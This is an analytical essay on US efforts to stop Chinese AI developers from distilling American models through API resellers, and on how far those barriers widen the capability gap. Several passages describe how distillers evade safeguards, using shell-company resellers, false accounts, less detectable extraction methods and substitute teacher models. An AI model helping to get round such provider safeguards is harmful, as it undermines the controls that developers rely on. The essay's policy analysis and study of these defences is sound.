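In their November article for Lawfare, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman call the resale trade illegal and argue that the US government has the legal tools to act against it. The government could impose emergency sanctions on named operators of account networks, and prosecutors could charge those who use stolen cards or false identities. The bill in Congress would give the government a reason to investigate them systematically.

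Uren thinks such efforts would have little effect, mainly because distillers are only some of the resellers' customers, so the trade would survive even if every laboratory stopped buying. He sees the records that laboratories want as a by-product of this larger business. He expects resellers to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban on the models.

The President can sanction a transfer station in Beijing that resells API access, but if its owner has no American assets and takes payment in yuan through WeChat, there may be nothing to freeze. The software that resellers use is also hard to stop. A House committee found that GitHub users had copied and modified two of these programs about 11,000 times.

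Sanctions should work better on businesses that rely on services outside China, such as suppliers of foreign payment cards or large account pools with servers abroad. They would also make sense against the reseller that Anthropic says MiniMax set up through a shell company, because the government could connect that reseller to an AI laboratory.

The shopping site Taobao may be the best target for US pressure. The House committee found that leading listings for Claude on the site showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. Taobao belongs to Alibaba, which has American investors and operations and so has much more to lose than an anonymous reseller. The US government could demand that Alibaba remove the listings. Sellers would then move to Telegram or private groups, but they would lose an easy way to find customers.

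Higher prices for resold access would affect laboratories less than students. If enforcement raised the price from 15 cents to 50 cents per dollar of official usage, a student might give up. A laboratory would pay $50,000 instead of $15,000 for answers that officially cost $100,000, which is still cheap for a company training a large model. But losing the students would also hurt distillers, who would have fewer recorded exchanges to buy and less ordinary traffic to hide among.

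Dagher, Xiao and Feldman are right that Washington could do more, and it could probably shrink the trade. But Uren's doubts about ending it seem justified. He considers penalties against specific companies more promising, though they face a political obstacle. Alibaba is easy to find and has business in the United States, but punishing it could damage US-China trade relations as a whole. The postponed blacklist supports his prediction that the administration would avoid this. The technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* concludes instead that a country can't stop software at its border and should strengthen its own defences.

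### China's position

The Chinese government denies the allegations and accuses Washington of double standards, since American companies also distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

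Moonshot made its own denial in July, telling China's National Business Daily that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture, The Business Times reports. That denial addresses the claim that distillation made K3 good, but not Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly sent customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's explanation and Anthropic's claim could both be true, since a company can improve its model's architecture while also distilling another model.

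Chinese commentators also object to the evidence behind American penalties. After Commerce blacklisted Apex, the industry analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Washington increasingly acts on presumed risks instead of proven violations. The criticism has some force here, because Commerce described a risk of diversion without detailing anything Apex had done. American law allows this, but a company then has few specific claims to rebut.

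In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the distillation allegations to contain Chinese developers. China would gain little by banning Claude or ChatGPT, which already don't serve the mainland. Just Security argues that restrictions on critical minerals would matter more, because China has used them before and the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths. The threat of such restrictions probably influences Washington more than the denials do, because blacklisting a laboratory to protect Anthropic's revenue could lead China to cut off supplies to American manufacturers.

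Most transfer stations also break China's own rules on registering AI services, and parts of the trade may be illegal because they bypass the country's internet controls without permission. Beijing could therefore close resellers without accepting the American accusations, and its police can act against operators beyond the reach of American sanctions. But it may see little reason to use its police to enforce American companies' terms of service, particularly when Chinese programmers and developers benefit from the access.

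## How far the measures slow Chinese developers

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to end distillation soon, so any delay to Chinese developers has to come mostly from the American companies' own barriers. The case for those barriers rests on four claims:

1. Data distilled from American models contributes a lot to Chinese ones.
2. The barriers reduce the amount or quality of that data.
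3. Chinese developers can't cheaply replace what they lose.
4. The resulting delay is worth what the barriers cost.

The first three must all be true at once. Even if distilled data is valuable and the barriers keep most of it out, a company that can buy equally good data elsewhere for slightly more would hardly slow down.

### How much distilled data contributes

American security agencies make the strongest claim about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. According to Caixin Global, the agencies' September advisory calls it "the core — not merely a supplement — of their AI development strategy". Anthropic also considers the benefit large, but it has not published an estimate of how much Claude's answers improved any Chinese model. It can see the requests but not the training that follows. Even Just Security, which supports penalties for distillers, concedes that the gain is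 hard to measure from outside.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects after Anthropic's first disclosures in February 2026, tried to estimate how much distillation could help Chinese developers from the amount of data they collected. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax at about 160 billion to 410 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. He therefore thought the data could meaningfully improve a model, though he doubted that it was a crucial factor. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

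Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July, which is 120 billion to 300 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption about tokens per exchange. Some of those exchanges may have been short or served other purposes, but the total is no longer too small to matter.

Lambert has a better argument for doubting the agencies, which is that the amount of data is a poor guide to its effect. Answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse. In *How distillation is used today*, he adds that builders of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works best. He also thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The student has to make its own attempts during this training, so a company can't replace them with Claude's.

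*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, based on Beren's experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models. It argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert cites the Chinese companies' published research as evidence that they are very good at this reinforcement learning.

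But a good starting point can help a lot. The small student that copied GPT-5.6 Luna's actions would earn far more rewards in later reinforcement learning. Lambert himself expects distillation to be very useful when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that they value the data. According to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean summary of reporting by The Information, Chinese developers keep internal teams that work only on distillation. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays an October report, also by The Information, that the two companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs for their newest models. Developers might distil even if the data were merely cheaper than the alternative.

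Calling distillation "the core" therefore seems too strong for companies that design their own models and run large-scale reinforcement learning, though "not crucial" now seems too weak. Distillation could also narrow the gap with American companies by less than it improves Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a technique helps companies with little computing power keep up only if it helps them much more than it helps their richer rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can distil their own unreleased models, with full access to the reasoning.

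### Stopping, delaying and raising costs

A barrier can stop a distiller from ever getting usable data from the protected model, delay it in reaching a given level of ability, or only make it use more money, labour or computing power to get there on time. Needing more of a resource also causes a delay if the distiller runs short of it. An extra $1 million for accounts wouldn't delay Alibaba, but needing weeks of its best researchers' time might.

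The extraction campaigns show that the barriers did not stop Chinese companies from collecting answers. The newest defences come much closer to stopping them from collecting raw reasoning. Anthropic announced on October 12 that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had limited how reasoning traces can move between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to block extraction, begun charging for some of the requests it blocks, and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

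Employees of Chinese AI companies also told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to obtain the full reasoning of the strongest American models. Unlike Anthropic, they have no obvious interest in praising its defences.

A fall of 90% to 99% would leave a distiller who had been collecting a million traces with 10,000 to 100,000. That is a serious loss for a company that wants a million examples for fine-tuning, but even 10,000 is ten times the number that *s1* used to nearly double a student model's score on a mathematics exam. The figure also leaves out answers, summaries and agents' actions, which a student model can learn from. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a distiller's switch to a less detectable method could be mistaken for a success of the defences. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the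 results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last.

The recent fall came mostly from the protection of reasoning traces and from better detection. The regional block and the ownership rule can't have contributed much, because both were already in force during the largest campaigns. They do force distillers to use false accounts, which cost money and give Anthropic grounds for a ban.

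The quality of the answers may also have fallen. Chinese developers told The Information that American models give shallower answers to suspicious requests or pass them to a weaker model, and that some OpenAI models answer less well when an account asks too many questions in an hour. These are users' impressions, but they match the countermeasures that the security agencies recommend.

The best evidence of an actual delay is Zhipu's late flagship model, GLM-5.5. An anonymous source in a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, partly blamed the safeguards. According to the report, Zhipu had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but November's chip rule could push the release into 2027. On this account, the safeguards explain at most a month or two of the delay, and other causes contributed to that part too. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the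 model Zhipu released in late November, and training at a new size often brings new problems.

Another anonymous source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, but did not say by how much. These accounts and the October figures are good evidence of higher costs and weaker evidence of a short delay.

### What a distiller can use instead

As safeguards made Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to distil, Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta, according to the Reuters report. A single developer's barrier therefore deprives a distiller only of the difference between that developer's model and the next best one it can reach. If distilling Gemini improves a skill nearly as much as distilling Claude, blocking Claude achieves little. OpenAI's experience fits this, since it linked a campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but that campaign began in July, before Anthropic's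 main improvements to its safeguards.

Recorded exchanges from resellers are cheap, but they no longer contain raw reasoning and mostly cover ordinary programming. Open-weight models provide complete traces without an account, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* mentions distillation as one of the things that open weights allow. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, on average, since January 2026. Several of these open-weight models are Chinese, though, so they help smaller companies more than the leading Chinese developers. A smaller company can learn a lot from Moonshot's model, but Moonshot can't learn much that is new from a model no better than its own.

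People can also write the training examples. Beren expects that Chinese experts could produce data as good as what Western suppliers sell, and says companies prefer distillation because hiring and managing experts is slow and expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than ByteDance or Xiaomi, which have plenty of data from their own products. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes China's business in specialised training data as still at a very early stage. Expert data could replace distilled data within a few years, but not in time for a model due next spring.

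The most important substitute for distillation is reinforcement learning, in which the student model practises on tasks that a program can check. The obstacle is computing power, most of which goes on generating the model's attempts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Lambert sees distillation as a way round this shortage, since a company that buys Claude's answers is in effect using Anthropic's chips.

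Chip controls and barriers to distillation strengthen each other. A company that can no longer distil from a stronger model needs more chips for training, and a shortage of chips increases its need for distillation. This makes the barriers more useful, but also makes it harder to say which policy delayed GLM-5.5.

### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by looking backwards, at how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Estimating it requires a forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward-looking gap.

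Both depend on how one measures ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index rests on a statistical model in which a score depends on the ability of the AI and the difficulty of the test:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the test's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply the score rises with ability. If $C$ equals $D$, the model should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many models and tests at once puts them all on one scale, even if some models never took some tests. An easy test that every leading model passes has little effect on how they compare.

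On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on its own tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a more recent Epoch comparison between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the overall gap at six to seven months.

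| Source | Chinese models | Measure | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Its own set of tests | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Comparison with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
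| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The lowest estimate comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent work and fairly short programming tasks, where Chinese developers are strong. CAISI's figure is higher partly because CAISI uses some private tests, which companies can't prepare for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The article also notes that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

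Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. These scores don't show how many months DeepSeek is behind. If the leading models' scores are bunched together, two points could represent a few weeks of progress or half a year. The most reasonable estimate of the gap is around six months for general ability and less for programming.

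Two estimates suggest how large the gap between Chinese and American developers would be without help from American models. People at DeepSeek estimated that a complete end to distillation would widen it to nine months from the current three to six, an increase of three to six months. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't closely follow American ones. That adds about seven months, but it includes much more than distillation, such as copying proven techniques, buying the same training tasks and reading American research. The two figures are compatible, since distillation alone should make less difference than all of these together. Both are informed guesses, and the DeepSeek figure became public through a single anonymous source.

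Barriers that work imperfectly would cause only part of this delay. Suppose distillation is worth four and a half months, the barriers remove half of that benefit, and substitutes recover half of the loss:

$$4.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.1 \text{ months}$$

The two halves are assumptions, but the result is about the size of delay that the account of GLM-5.5 suggests.

### Why a steady gap settles nothing

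The gap could stay at six months after a barrier is introduced because the barrier had no effect, or because Chinese developers made up a two-month delay by renting more chips abroad.

Chinese researchers most often cite chips as the cause of their gap with American developers. In Mint's January 2026 article *Chinese AI developers say they can't beat America without better chips*, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said the gap might be widening. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said just serving customers used up most of his team's resources. Talent matters too. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what leading American ones do.

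The gap also depends on when American companies release their models. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. If OpenAI had delayed both by a month for more safety tests, the same K3 would have had a gap of 3.4 to 4.3 months. scaling01 suspected that American companies were withholding their strongest models that summer.

Changes in the gap are easy to misread as effects of the measures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Google and Anthropic began hiding their reasoning traces midway between the last two dates, but American companies also released much stronger models in those months, so hiding the traces may not be what widened the gap. The British estimates then show the gap narrowing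 in 2026, while the barriers were getting tighter. SCSP warns that these scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

### Kimi K3

Both sides cite Moonshot's Kimi K3 more than any other model. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. US officials attributed K3's performance to Fable, which they said Moonshot had distilled.

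The exact dates make that explanation even more doubtful. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and the shutdown took up 18 of those days, so Moonshot had at most about 19 days to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Opus, which Anthropic says Moonshot used heavily, is a much more likely teacher.

K3 did more than reproduce Opus, however. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable on 12. It also took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, whose chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. A student model that beats every available teacher at a task must have gained some of its ability elsewhere. But distillation may still have given K3 a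 better start, and Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well.

The tests Moonshot chose also favoured K3. scaling01 points out that they included no cybersecurity and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for those models. In another test, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, while the best American models achieved it 20 times on average.

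The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this uneven profile. This is plausible because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs, and American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. The two institutes switched off those safeguards when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that a distiller would rarely have seen. But Moonshot could produce the same profile without distillation if it spent its computing power on coding and neglected cyberattacks.

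K3's success may also be due to its size, since it is nearly twice as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro and larger models usually perform better. Moonshot credits the model's architecture. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, because nobody has published results for a version of K3 trained without the distilled data. Moonshot could run that comparison on a smaller model, but it has little reason to publish the results.

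Moonshot's K3 was within three points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but by late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The wider gap may not be due to the barriers, because American companies had released a new generation of models in the meantime and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in ways that hurt Chinese models. Moonshot had also reportedly distilled GPT-6 Astra for K3.1 Pro, so the barriers hadn't deprived it of a strong teacher model.

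### What a better test would look like

A good natural experiment needs a sudden loss of access that affects some developers much more than others while their chips, staff and plans stay the same. One could then compare how much each group slowed down:

$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose companies that relied on distillation and companies that didn't had both been gaining 1.2 ECI points a month. After the loss of access, the reliant companies gain 0.8 and the others 1.0. The reliant companies slowed by 0.4 points, but 0.2 of that affected both groups and probably had another cause, such as a shortage of chips. The remaining 0.2 points a month is the effect of the barrier. Over six months that adds up to 1.2 points, or one month of progress at the old rate.

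The 18 days without Fable were too short to show how far such measures slow Chinese developers, and distillers could use other models. Anthropic's safeguards of autumn 2026 offer a better test, but the chip rule followed within weeks, which makes the two effects hard to separate. That rule hits Moonshot especially hard because the company prefers to rent computing power overseas. There are also only a handful of leading Chinese developers, each releasing a major model every few months, so one failed training run could determine the result.

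A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train two copies of the same capable open-weight model, one on data that a distiller could collect before the new safeguards and the other on data it could collect afterwards. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take the same private tests. The reinforcement learning is essential because it might erase or enlarge the first copy's lead. Anthropic or OpenAI could supply the data to a trusted body such as the UK AI Security Institute. The experiment would measure how much the safeguards reduce the benefit of distillation, but not how well a determined company could make up for the loss.

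### Whether the delay is worth the cost

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to fight distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. This is on top of the hundreds of millions of dollars it expected to lose through the ownership rule. The measures also affect customers. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its safeguards block, even if the customer gets no answer. It says the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that figure applies to each request, a programmer whose agents send 850 requests a day could have nearly one a day wrongly blocked. Other customers have had to rewrite software, hand over identity documents or work without readable reasoning.

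Delaying a competitor by a month may justify the measures for Anthropic as a business, since most of its sales go to customers who want the best model available. The public benefit depends on how people use the month. K3, for example, which anyone can download, attempted cyberattacks in the British and American tests despite its safeguards, and completed the full simulated attack in one of ten tries. Another month to repair vulnerable systems before such a model is available would help defenders, but only if they know the model is coming and use the time.

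Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American developers can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead of China, so a longer lead leaves more room for caution. Qian asked people in Washington who held this view how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a clear target, a government could keep seeking a longer lead indefinitely.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that if Chinese developers depend on learning from new American models, a six-month delay in American releases could set them back by roughly six months as well. Barriers that push Chinese companies to build their own supplies of data and expertise would weaken that dependence. The barriers might therefore lengthen the American lead now but make a later American slowdown riskier.
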